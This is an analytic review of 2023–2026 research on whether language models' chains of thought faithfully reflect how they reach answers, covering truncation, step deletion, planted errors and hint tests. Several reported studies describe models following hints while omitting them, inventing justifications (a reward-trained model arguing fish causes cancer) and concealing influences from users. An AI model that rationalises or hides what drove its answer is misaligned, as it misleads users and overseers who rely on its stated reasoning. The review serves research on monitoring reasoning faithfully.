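A chain of thought can be correct through its last step and still fail to determine the answer. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that Claude gave 34 wrong answers on logic problems nested seven levels deep. In all 34 cases, Claude correctly worked out "True" in the last step of the chain, then answered "False". When shown 31 of these chains again in new conversations, it read the correct value from every one.

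A disconnect between the written reasoning and the answer is rarely obvious, so researchers alter the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic established this approach in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut chains short, planted mistakes in them, reworded them and replaced them with rows of dots. Later experiments range from switching off the whole chain to changing a single number in it.

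### Necessity, sufficiency and completeness

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) separates three properties that these experiments can test. Here $P$ is the prompt, $C$ is the chain and $A$ is the answer. A chain is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer (low $H(A \mid C)$). It is complete if the prompt adds almost no further information about the answer once the chain is known ($I(P; A \mid C)$ close to zero). It is necessary if changing the chain changes the answer.

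A chain of thought that ends "so she bought 4" is sufficient because its text gives the answer. It isn't necessary if the model took the 4 straight from the question and would have answered 4 without the chain. A necessary chain can still be incomplete, for instance when a hint in the prompt also influences the answer but the chain doesn't mention it. A reader can judge sufficiency from the text alone, but testing necessity takes an experiment, because the transcript looks the same whether or not the answer depended on the chain.

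Jia and colleagues say that a faithful chain needs all three properties. But a chain can have all three and still be a bad argument. Maya's circular solution would be an example if the model's answer followed the solution's first line and nothing else in the prompt affected the answer.

Other papers define necessity and sufficiency differently. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines both in terms of the correct answer, so a chain is sufficient to the extent that inserting it would turn a wrong answer into a right one. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) apply the terms to single steps, with necessity as the share of steps whose removal changes the answer and sufficiency as the share that can each bring the answer back alone.

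### Switching thinking off

The crudest intervention is to remove the whole chain of thought. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models the Law School Admission Test, a multiple-choice exam in logical reasoning and reading comprehension. Of these, only GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 let users turn off the thinking that comes before the reply. On a 77-question test released after the models' training data ends, turning it off reduced GPT-5's correct answers from 76 to 72 and Claude's from 76 to 70.

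The results are more reliable on a larger set of 1,037 older questions. GPT-5 got 12 wrong with thinking and 47 without it, while Claude got 22 wrong with thinking and 48 without it. Claude's loss was almost entirely in logical reasoning, where its accuracy fell by 3.9 points, compared with 0.2 points in reading comprehension.

Both models still answered about 95% of the questions correctly with thinking off, but they may have written out some steps anyway. Ku's default prompt asked for the answer but left a model free to write an explanation in the reply before naming a letter. The contribution of writing could therefore be larger than measured.

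Ku takes the result as evidence that the thinking contributes substantively to the answer. The result shows that the thinking phase helps, but removing a chain removes both its content and the extra computation that each token allows. Two small models in the same study, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's chains, write their thinking in the same format but scored below 64%, so the format alone isn't enough.

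### Cutting the chain short

Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test cuts off a model's chain of thought partway and makes the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer it would have given after the full chain, it didn't need the missing steps.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared this test with two others on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in each chain, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. A probe predicted it from the model's internal activations. A forced-answer prompt made the model choose A, B, C or D immediately. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option that the written reasoning had reached, or replied "N/A" if it had not reached one.

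The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 school, university and professional subjects and mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the first step, long before the reader could name an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over the course of a chain. A difference of zero means they rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The researchers call the MMLU chains performative because the model keeps writing as if undecided when its answer can already be read from its activations.

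For GPT-OSS, hard questions roughly halved the mismatch but did not remove it. The difference was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, and forced answers gave similar results (0.334 and 0.185). GPT-OSS writes fewer steps, which makes its curves noisier, and noise may account for some of the difference. The measure also misses a constant lead, so the difference would be zero if the probe were 20 points ahead of the reader throughout.

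Two of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought illustrate these results. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe predicted the model's final answer with over 90% confidence from the end of the prompt onward. On a question about Python, the probe at first predicted the answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38 the model noted that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction switched at about the same time.

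A model may still be reasoning after a probe can read its answer. Someone who suspects that the answer is B and then checks A, C and D is reasoning, even if they still choose B. Boppana and colleagues tested how much the later text mattered by ending DeepSeek-R1's chains as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence. On MMLU, this kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens, so any later checking seldom changed the result. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half of the tokens, so even the chains that looked genuine had long stretches that added little accuracy.

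Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested whether the correct answer appears in a model's activations at the same point as in its written reasoning, using nine open models and seven benchmarks. At each step, they used the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into next-token probabilities, to check whether the correct answer's probability had passed 30%. This matched whether the answer had appeared in the text on 61.9% of steps. Most of the mismatches were steps that barely changed the internal probability. Replacing the text of such steps lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, a difference well within chance.

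But Li and colleagues also found that chains tended to help accuracy most where this agreement was lowest, which is hard to reconcile with a simple division between performative reasoning on easy questions and genuine reasoning on hard ones. The two groups used different instruments, which may have affected their results. Boppana and colleagues found that a probe applied to one token at a time did little better than chance on long chains, and succeeded only when it combined information from many tokens.

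### Deleting one step

Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models, most of them large commercial systems, by removing one sentence from a chain of thought and asking for the answer again. Removing a sentence changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time when it was judging whether a film review was positive, and 8.8% of the time on GSM8K. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 14.8% and 4.8%. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini was at the other extreme, with 88.3% and 87.5%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write "decorative" reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the steps matter.

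Neither half of this conclusion is reliable. The prompt still includes the question after each deletion, so the model can work out the missing sentence again. A low score shows that the model could solve that problem without being given that sentence. A strong model can easily finish a grade-school word problem when five of its six steps are already written.

Chains also contain redundant support. Suppose a model finds Maya's 4 notebooks by algebra and then confirms the answer by adding up the prices. Deleting a step from either argument leaves the other intact, so no single deletion will change the answer. Basu and Chakraborty reply that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer, which they consider absurd. But their own bound makes 1,000 the maximum, not the minimum. They argue that with $k$ independent routes, necessity can be at most $1/k$.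 A necessity of 0.001 therefore means that $k$ is at most 1,000, a condition that two routes would satisfy.

The high scores look doubtful for a different reason. When o4-mini saw a film review with one sentence of its own reasoning, it returned its original verdict only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between the two possible verdicts would have matched about half the time, and a model that can read the review in the prompt should do much better. More likely, o4-mini often returned no readable answer, which would count as a changed answer and inflate its necessity score. Two models derived from DeepSeek-R1 also fell below half, at 44% and 40%.

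Basu and Chakraborty had already encountered one such failure. On a news-classification task, their program for extracting answers at first picked up the wrong words from Claude's replies, and they measured Claude's necessity at 73%. After they corrected the program, it was 3.5%.

A comparison within the same models is more convincing. Basu and Chakraborty wrote some reviews with one clear cue and others with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Necessity was higher on the conflicting reviews, rising from 3% to 35% for Claude, from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS. When no single observation determines the verdict, removing one is more likely to change it.

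When several steps support the same answer, removing one may change little even if the model uses it, so a test should also weaken the other steps. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of each step twice, once with the rest of the chain intact and once with it disturbed, and averages the two. Some steps still had little effect, including some in which the model writes that it is re-checking its work.

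Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a step without editing the chain. They restart the model 50 times from just before the step and from just after it, let it finish each time, and record the proportion of runs that reach its original answer. The step's importance is the difference between the two proportions. In one geometry solution, two sentences begin by suggesting that there may be an error somewhere. One made no difference, while the other, which led to a sign error in the coordinates of a point, raised the proportion from about 52% to about 94%. When Du and colleagues asked language models to identify the important steps from the text alone, the models did only moderately well.

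Du and colleagues use the same method to draw a conclusion it can't support. With its thinking mode on, a small Qwen model was already likely to reach the correct answer from the first step in 61% of its responses, up from 24% with thinking off. They infer that thinking helps because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But after each restart, the model still writes the rest of the chain, and it may need those steps to find the answer. Similarly, someone who reliably multiplies 17 by 24 on paper is likely to succeed even before they start writing, but they may still need the paper. Only forcing the model to answer without the remaining steps can show whether it has already solved the problem or still needs to work it out.

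### Planting an error

The most fine-grained intervention corrupts one step and leaves the rest of the chain in place. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* includes prompts for inserting a made-up theorem or the start of an unrelated train of thought, but most experiments use simpler mistakes.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, begin with questions that a model has answered correctly in at least three written steps. They change the step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, delete everything after it, and make the model continue from there. On GSM8K, they change a number or an operation. On the other benchmarks, they use five kinds of verbal error, such as confidently asserting a wrong option, ruling out the right one or reversing a conclusion.

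In one example, a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more and has 8 in the original step, but buys 7 more and has 12 in the altered step. The model can then ignore the error and continue with 8 apples, correct it by pointing out that the number in the problem is 3, or follow it and continue with 12. The question remains in the model's context, so the model always has the information it needs to recover.

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model, and produced 21,238 continuations. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of logic, language and calculation tasks that earlier models did poorly on. All figures are percentages.

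| Benchmark | Accuracy before the change | Ignored | Corrected | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

Gemma followed the error more often on benchmarks it found harder. Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer comes to depend on its written reasoning only as tasks approach the limit of what the model can do.

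GSM8K was both the easiest benchmark and the only one with numerical errors, so the study included a matched test to separate the effects of difficulty and error type. Gemma followed verbal errors on GSM8K 6.5% of the time, close to the 3.9% for numerical ones. On multistep arithmetic, a calculation task from BIG-Bench Hard, it followed numerical errors 64.5% of the time, about sixteen times the rate for such errors on GSM8K. In a regression on all 28,584 continuations, including the new ones, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and error type for 0.8%.

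That split makes the type of error look less important than it is. On the same multistep arithmetic task, Gemma followed verbal errors only 18.6% of the time, 46 percentage points less than numerical ones. In college mathematics, an MMLU subject, the difference was reversed, with 52.2% for verbal errors and at most 18.6% for numerical ones. The regression also ranks multistep arithmetic as the hardest of its four levels, although verbal errors succeeded less often there than on MMLU as a whole. Whether a planted error succeeds depends on both the difficulty of the task and whether the error involves the calculation the model is doing.

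Jia and Mu regard the comparison between MMLU subjects as their cleanest evidence because all subjects have the same format and the same set of errors. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%.

Lucky guesses may explain part of this. The experiment keeps only questions that Gemma first answered correctly, and each question has four options. If Gemma guesses at random when it can't work out the answer, about three in five of its correct answers in college mathematics were guesses, compared with one in forty in psychology. A planted error can easily change a guess. In those cases the answer does depend on the text, but only because the model had little other basis for choosing.

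Two people also labelled a sample of 500 continuations without seeing the original labels. They agreed every time on whether the model had followed the error, but found that the automatic scoring had misread some correct BIG-Bench Hard answers as wrong. By their labels, in a random part of the sample, the model followed the error 24% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and never on GSM8K. The order of the benchmarks is unchanged, but the 40.9% in the table is probably too high.

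The distinction between ignoring and correcting the error is much less certain, because it depends on the instructions given to the language model that grades the continuations. Among continuations that ended in the right answer, the share graded as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the grader's prompt. Suppose the planted step is "not(True) evaluates to True" and the model then uses the correct value, False, without comment. A clause in the main grading prompt counts this as a correction, but the human labellers counted it as ignoring the error. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether the model rejected the false claim or paid no attention to it.

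Jia and Mu tested only small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On every benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma and followed planted errors more often, up to 65.5% of them on BIG-Bench Hard. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed only 2.7% of the errors on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, despite being less accurate than Gemma. Jia and Mu attribute this to a self-checking habit that comes from reasoning training. But they planted the errors in the text this model writes after its thinking. If that thinking was still in its context, the model could have recovered just by using it.

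There is less evidence on larger models. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that planted arithmetic errors lowered accuracy by 18% on average, but by only 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for the largest Qwen3 model. Small models lost the most. Saffarini, in *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, ran 1,320 trials on eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model had to give one answer by following the corrupted reasoning and another by starting from scratch. The newest models met Saffarini's criterion for causal dependence in 67% to 69% of trials and the smallest in 35% to 42%. This looks like the reverse of the trend in *Fragile Thoughts*, but Saffarini told the models to follow the corrupted steps, and a model that can do so on request may not rely on them unprompted.

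The position of the answer can also distort these experiments. Many chains end with a line such as "The answer is 4", and *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows that models asked to answer from a finished chain tend to copy that line. Corrupting an earlier step then has little effect and corrupting the last line has a large one, wherever the computation took place. The paper's probes suggest that models with 3 to 32 billion parameters had not settled on their answers early while writing. Jia and Mu avoid most of this problem by deleting everything after the altered step. The problem remains when their verbal errors state a wrong option outright. Gemma followed these errors 31.0% of the time on MMLU, compared with 8.5% for errors that only contradicted a fact.

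### What an ignored error shows

A model may be reasoning even if its answer doesn't depend on its written steps. The same is true of people. A bookkeeper who finds "5 + 3 = 12" halfway down a page and carries on with 8 has done better than one who carries on with 12, but a test of whether the answer depends on the written steps would give the second bookkeeper the higher score.

A model can ignore a planted error in its written reasoning because it had already solved the problem internally, because it noticed the mistake and recalculated without writing that down, or because it remembered the answer. Only remembering the answer counts against reasoning, but the experiment gives the same result in all three cases. Jia and Mu acknowledge that a model may often ignore errors even if its chain of thought accurately reflects what it computed. Their experiment tests whether the text affects the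 answer, but does not test whether the computation shaped the text.

High dependence on the written steps is not a reliable sign of good reasoning either. In one example from *Fragile Thoughts*, GPT-4o-mini accepts a wrong intermediate number without checking it, then calculates correctly from it to a wrong answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Loffgren and Kotadia, 2026) reports that corrupting Gemma's reasoning on a set of artificial logic problems improved its accuracy, which means the original reasoning affected the answers but made them less accurate.

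These experiments can show which problems a model needs to reason through in writing. Du and colleagues found that responses to easy school problems often contained no step that mattered much to the answer, whereas responses to AIME competition problems almost always contained at least one. Experiments with forced answers and planted errors gave similar results, with the exceptions already noted. A problem that is hard for a 2-billion-parameter model may be trivial for one a hundred times larger, so the rates for small models don't apply directly to the systems that produced the proofs of 2026.

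### Whether intermediate tokens need their apparent meaning

The tokens may also help for reasons unrelated to what they appear to mean. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) by training small models to write a row of dots before answering. In one of their two artificial problems, the models had to decide whether a list contained three numbers that add up to zero. Models that wrote dots solved problems that models answering immediately could not. The dots carry no information about the problem, so the benefit must have come from the extra computation the model does while processing them.

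In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues in Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Before each path, the training data included a record of the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. The trained models often produced a correct path after an invalid record. Other models, trained on records from unrelated mazes, performed about as well as those trained on the correct records, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

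Kambhampati and colleagues argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) that training rewards intermediate tokens for leading to correct answers but does not require them to mean what a human reader takes them to mean. On this view, a chain of thought resembles reasoning because the model learned from text that people wrote while reasoning.

In an earlier study, Lanham and colleagues replaced ordinary chains of thought with dots, and their models gained nothing from the dots. Pfau and colleagues found that models learned to use dots only with specially designed training. Dots allow a model to do more calculations in parallel, but unlike written steps, they can't feed an intermediate result back into the model as new input, which a long calculation requires.

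The maze models learned a single formal task from scratch, whereas a language model is first trained on a vast body of text in which "7" and "not" already have regular uses. Experiments with planted errors show that these uses persist. If the content of the steps were irrelevant, changing 3 apples to 7 could not lead a model to answer 12. Jia and Mu also found that continuations that built on the error reused more of the planted material than those that ignored it.

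The experiments with dots and mazes therefore prove that intermediate tokens can help without meaning what they appear to mean, but not that this usually happens in large language models. On hard arithmetic it evidently doesn't. Du and colleagues cite a middle position from Levy and others (2025), who treat a chain as an "externalized computational state". On that account the text is working memory, and its contents can matter a great deal without explaining the answer to a reader. Similarly, a mathematician's scratch paper may contain a number that the whole solution depends on, with no indication of why it is there.

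### Multi-step inference inside the network

If a model can answer without relying on its written reasoning because it has already worked out the answer, its activations should show signs of that work. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found such signs using a method called circuit tracing (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). The method breaks a model's activity into features, patterns that researchers can often match to a concept, and estimates how strongly each feature affects others.

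Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it supplied the next word, "Austin", without writing any intermediate steps. Inside the network, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

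This is the same kind of intervention as changing a written step, except that the model never wrote this step down. Replacing the intermediate state changed the answer to the new state's capital. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that change, so the model must have been combining two facts. The traced circuit also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which means the shortcut and the two-step inference operated side by side.

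At least for short inferences, this result weakens the argument that a model isn't reasoning if its answer doesn't depend on its written chain of thought. But a network has a fixed number of layers, and each step of an inference uses some of them, which limits how many steps the model can complete before producing a token. To go beyond that limit, it has to write something down and read it back.

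How often models use such internal inference is unknown. Jia and Mu point out that circuit tracing is laborious and covers individual examples, while their own method covers thousands of continuations but doesn't reveal the mechanism behind any of them. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they describe come from that quarter.

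## Whether models report what influenced their answers

A chain of thought can drive a model's answer without mentioning a hint that pushed the chain toward that answer. Corrupting or deleting steps in the chain can't reveal this omission, because the hint is in the prompt.

### How a hint test works

A hint test compares a model's answers to the same multiple-choice question with and without a cue that points to one of the options. A case counts only if the model chose a different option without the cue and switched to the hinted one with it. A grader, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought from each of these cases and decides whether the model says the cue influenced its answer. The raw score is the share of these cases in which it does.

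Some of the switches have nothing to do with the cue, since models don't always answer the same question the same way. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models switched for such reasons 1% to 5% of the time, compared with roughly 10% to 30% when they added a cue. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic correct for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Let $a_u$ be the answer without the hint, $a_h$ the answer with it and $h$ the hinted option. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, restate the score as

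$$\text{score} = \min\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\text{number of chains in } \mathcal{F} \text{ that credit the hint}}{|\mathcal{F}|},\ 1\right\}$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of questions with $a_u \neq h$ and $a_h = h$. The factor $\alpha$ estimates what share of these switches the hint really caused:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options. Among questions where the model did not first choose the hinted option, $p$ is the share on which it switches to the hinted option and $q$ is the share on which it switches to any other option.

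For example, a model might answer 1,000 such questions with four options each, switching to the hinted option on 200 ($p = 0.20$) and to one of the two remaining options on 80 ($q = 0.08$). That is about 40 chance switches to each of the two remaining options, and presumably about 40 of the switches to the hinted option are also due to chance. The hint therefore caused about 160 of the 200 switches, so $\alpha = 0.8$. If 60 of the 200 chains of thought credit the hint, the raw score is 60/200 = 0.30 and the corrected score is 60/160 = 0.375. Without the cap at 1, the corrected score could exceed 1 if some of the chance switchers also mentioned the hint.

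The correction assumes that a model changing its answer by chance is equally likely to switch to any other option. This is a poor assumption when the hint is correct, because the model's first answer must have been wrong, and a second attempt is more likely to be right than to land on another wrong answer. The test would then count some cases where the model fixed its own mistake as concealed use of the hint. *CRoS* (2026) avoids this by using only wrong hints, on questions that the model answers correctly without one. Its questions are also open-ended, so a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

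Hint tests also select for questions on which the model was undecided. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models MMLU questions hundreds of times each, with and without a hint. On average, the hint raised the log-odds of the suggested option, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by about the same amount whatever the option's original probability $p$, at least for $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9. If that amount were 2, an option would go from 10% to 45%, or from 40% to 83%, so the hint would make it more likely than not only in the second case.

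### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using models that predate reasoning training. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on the real question, and their explanations supported (A) on its merits without mentioning the pattern.

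Chua and Evans tested whether reasoning models report what influenced their answers more often than ordinary models do. One question asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Qwen's reasoning model QwQ correctly chose Mississippian, but switched to Hohokam after reading that a Stanford professor had chosen it. In one response it wrote that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another it attributed the mounds to the Hohokam without mentioning the professor. DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of its switches, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model. The rate was 47% for QwQ and 68% for Gemini's reasoning model, while the highest rate for an ordinary model was 13%.

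Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a claim that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the unauthorised-access hint, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

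They then tested whether more reasoning training would increase disclosure, on the theory that a model that relies more on its chain of thought would put more of its real reasons there. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, with a reward for correct answers. Disclosure at first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, then levelled off at 28% and 20%, respectively.

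In a second training experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. It learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned them in less than 2% of its chains of thought. It often made up a justification instead. For example, when a hint on a medical question marked fish as the food that raises cancer risk, the model wrote a long argument for that answer. The reward did not depend on mentioning the hint, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit a cue without learning to report it.

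In the largest survey, *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested twelve open reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of wrong hint. In 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint, the model switched to the hinted answer in response to one of the five kinds worded as text. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, the rate at which models disclosed the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses per token explained almost none of this variation ($R^2 = 0.07$). The kind of hint mattered more. Models credited a supposed earlier answer of their own 35.5% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9%, and a stolen answer key 79.4%.

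Young also searched each model's thinking and its final reply separately for words connected with the hint. The thinking contained such words in about 87.5% of cases and the reply in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it in what they show the user. "Suppress" is a strong word, because the prompt asked the model only to select one answer, and a reply of one letter and a sentence of explanation leaves out nearly everything in the thinking. Still, a user who sees only the reply learns much less about the hint than someone who can read the thinking.

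### Why DeepSeek-R1 scores anywhere from 0% to 95%

R1 appears in all three of the recent studies, with very different results.

| Study | Cue | What counts as disclosure | R1's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Six kinds, averaged | Names the hint as a reason | 39% |
| Chen and colleagues | Unauthorised access | Names the hint as a reason | 19% |
| Chua and Evans | Professor's opinion | Describes the cue's effect on the answer | 59% |
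| Chua and Evans | Black square beside an option | Describes the cue's effect on the answer | 25% |
| Chua and Evans | User asks "Are you sure?" | Describes the cue's effect on the answer | Near 0% |
| Young | Five kinds, pooled | Claude Sonnet 4 finds that the hint was a reason | 74.8% |
| Young | Five kinds, pooled | Matches a phrase, or two of three models find that the hint was a reason | 94.8% |

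Part of the difference comes from the cues. Chua and Evans held the definition fixed, and R1's score still fell from 59% to almost nothing as the cue changed. Young's hints were also more explicit than Chen and colleagues'. Young's unauthorised-access hint told the model to use the answer, while Chen and colleagues' let the model decide. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

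Young's averaging also raises the overall figure, because it pools all the switches and so gives the most weight to the hints that change the most answers. Stolen answer keys and leaked grading rules supplied 59% of the cases, and these two hints had the highest disclosure rates. Giving each of the five kinds of hint equal weight would lower the overall figure for the twelve models from 69.7% to 63.3%. The chance correction can't explain why Young's figures are higher, since it can only raise a score and Young's figures don't include it.

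The last two rows of the table come from the same R1 responses, so the difference between them must come from the grading. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), three graders scored all 10,276 switches. A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found disclosure in 74.4%. A pipeline that used the same patterns and passed the unmatched chains to a panel of three language models found it in 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, reading every chain, found it in 69.7%. The pipeline had to score at least as high as the patterns alone because the panel could only add to the matches.

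The graders disagreed most about the professor's opinion, where the pipeline found disclosure in 97.3% of cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. The pipeline alone found disclosure in 883 chains, and Sonnet alone in two. Cohen's kappa was only 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In a typical disputed chain, the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and writes that it "also" arrives at B. The pattern list counts this as disclosure because the chain mentions the professor. Sonnet rejects it because the chain presents the professor's view as incidental.

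Young considers both readings defensible, and each does suit a different purpose. Someone watching for suspicious cues only needs the model to mention them. But Sonnet's stricter reading is better for judging whether the model truthfully reports what influenced its answer. When the prompt left out the professor, the model chose a different answer, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false.

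The choice of grader changes the ranking of models as well as their scores. Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across the two graders, but these figures contradict that. Comparing models from different papers is therefore of little use unless the papers used the same grader.

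### Whether the test still works on newer models

A hint test can grade only answers that the hint changed, so it can't assess a model that ignores hints. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic reported that the model used hints much less than its predecessors did, and hardly at all in some settings. By the time of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card that September, the company believed it no longer had a workable test of this kind.

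Later results suggest that this was too pessimistic. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot (2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on graduate-level science questions. For each model, Dhoot chose 60 questions that it usually got right and put a wrong answer in the metadata as a hint. Every model chose the hinted answer without disclosing the hint more often than it chose that answer when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron to 38 points for GPT-5.5. One of Opus 4.8's chains of thought contains the line "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D", which comes close to describing a rationalisation as it happens.

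Dhoot separates how often a model follows a hint from how often it conceals having done so. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but had only an average concealment rate, while GPT-5.5 had the highest concealment rate but followed hints only moderately often. This distinction helps to settle the dispute, because better training can make a model follow fewer bad hints without making it more open about those it still follows. For their newest models, OpenAI and Google show outsiders only summaries of the models' thinking, so a summary may omit a hint that the model did mention.

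### Omission and falsehood

Luo and colleagues distinguish incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse incompleteness with unfaithfulness. A network does a great many calculations in parallel, and a chain of thought is a single sequence of text, so any chain must omit most of the causes.

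They first reproduced the usual result on three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. When a hint changed a model's answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint. They then examined what else these chains did, in one test by replacing the whole chain with three dots. With the professor hint, this changed the smallest Llama model's answer in roughly 20% to 40% of the cases flagged for not mentioning the hint, but usually in fewer than 20% for the other two models.

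They also drew many chains for each question and calculated the probability that at least one in $k$ would mention the hint. If $n$ chains switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of them mention the hint, this is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over questions. For Gemma with the professor hint it came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, because genuine unfaithfulness should stay flat however many chains they draw. But the measure rises with $k$ whenever a model mentions the hint occasionally. A model that did so in 13% of its chains on every question would score 0.13 for one chain and about 0.89 for sixteen. A user normally reads one chain, and in this example it would leave out the hint 87% of the time. With the metadata and black-square hints, the scores barely rose at all.

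Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the hint's effect through the chain of thought from its direct effect on the answer. Suppose the model gives the hinted option a probability of 0.1 when it sees the plain question and the chain it wrote for that question. If replacing that chain with one written under the hint that doesn't mention it raises the probability to 0.5, the indirect effect, through the chain, is 0.4. If restoring the original chain and adding the hint to the question gives 0.3, the direct effect is 0.2. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and dataset, so the chains that didn't mention the hint still influenced the answer and weren't just added after the model had settled on it.

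That finding concerns whether the chains affect the answers, and it doesn't show that the chains are truthful. A long argument that fish causes cancer would also push a model towards "fish" after the hint was removed. An invented justification can help produce an answer while giving a false account of why the model chose it.

Barez and colleagues take the opposite view of omission, since they say a faithful chain must be complete. Their practical advice is closer to Zaman and Srivastava's than the two titles suggest. In the 2025 version of their paper, they propose keeping chains of thought for communication, not treating them as sufficient explanations without further checks, and developing causal tests of what happens inside the model. Zaman and Srivastava also want causal tests, alongside hint tests. The two groups disagree mainly about whether an explanation is defective when it leaves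 out a decisive cause, or whether such omissions are normal.

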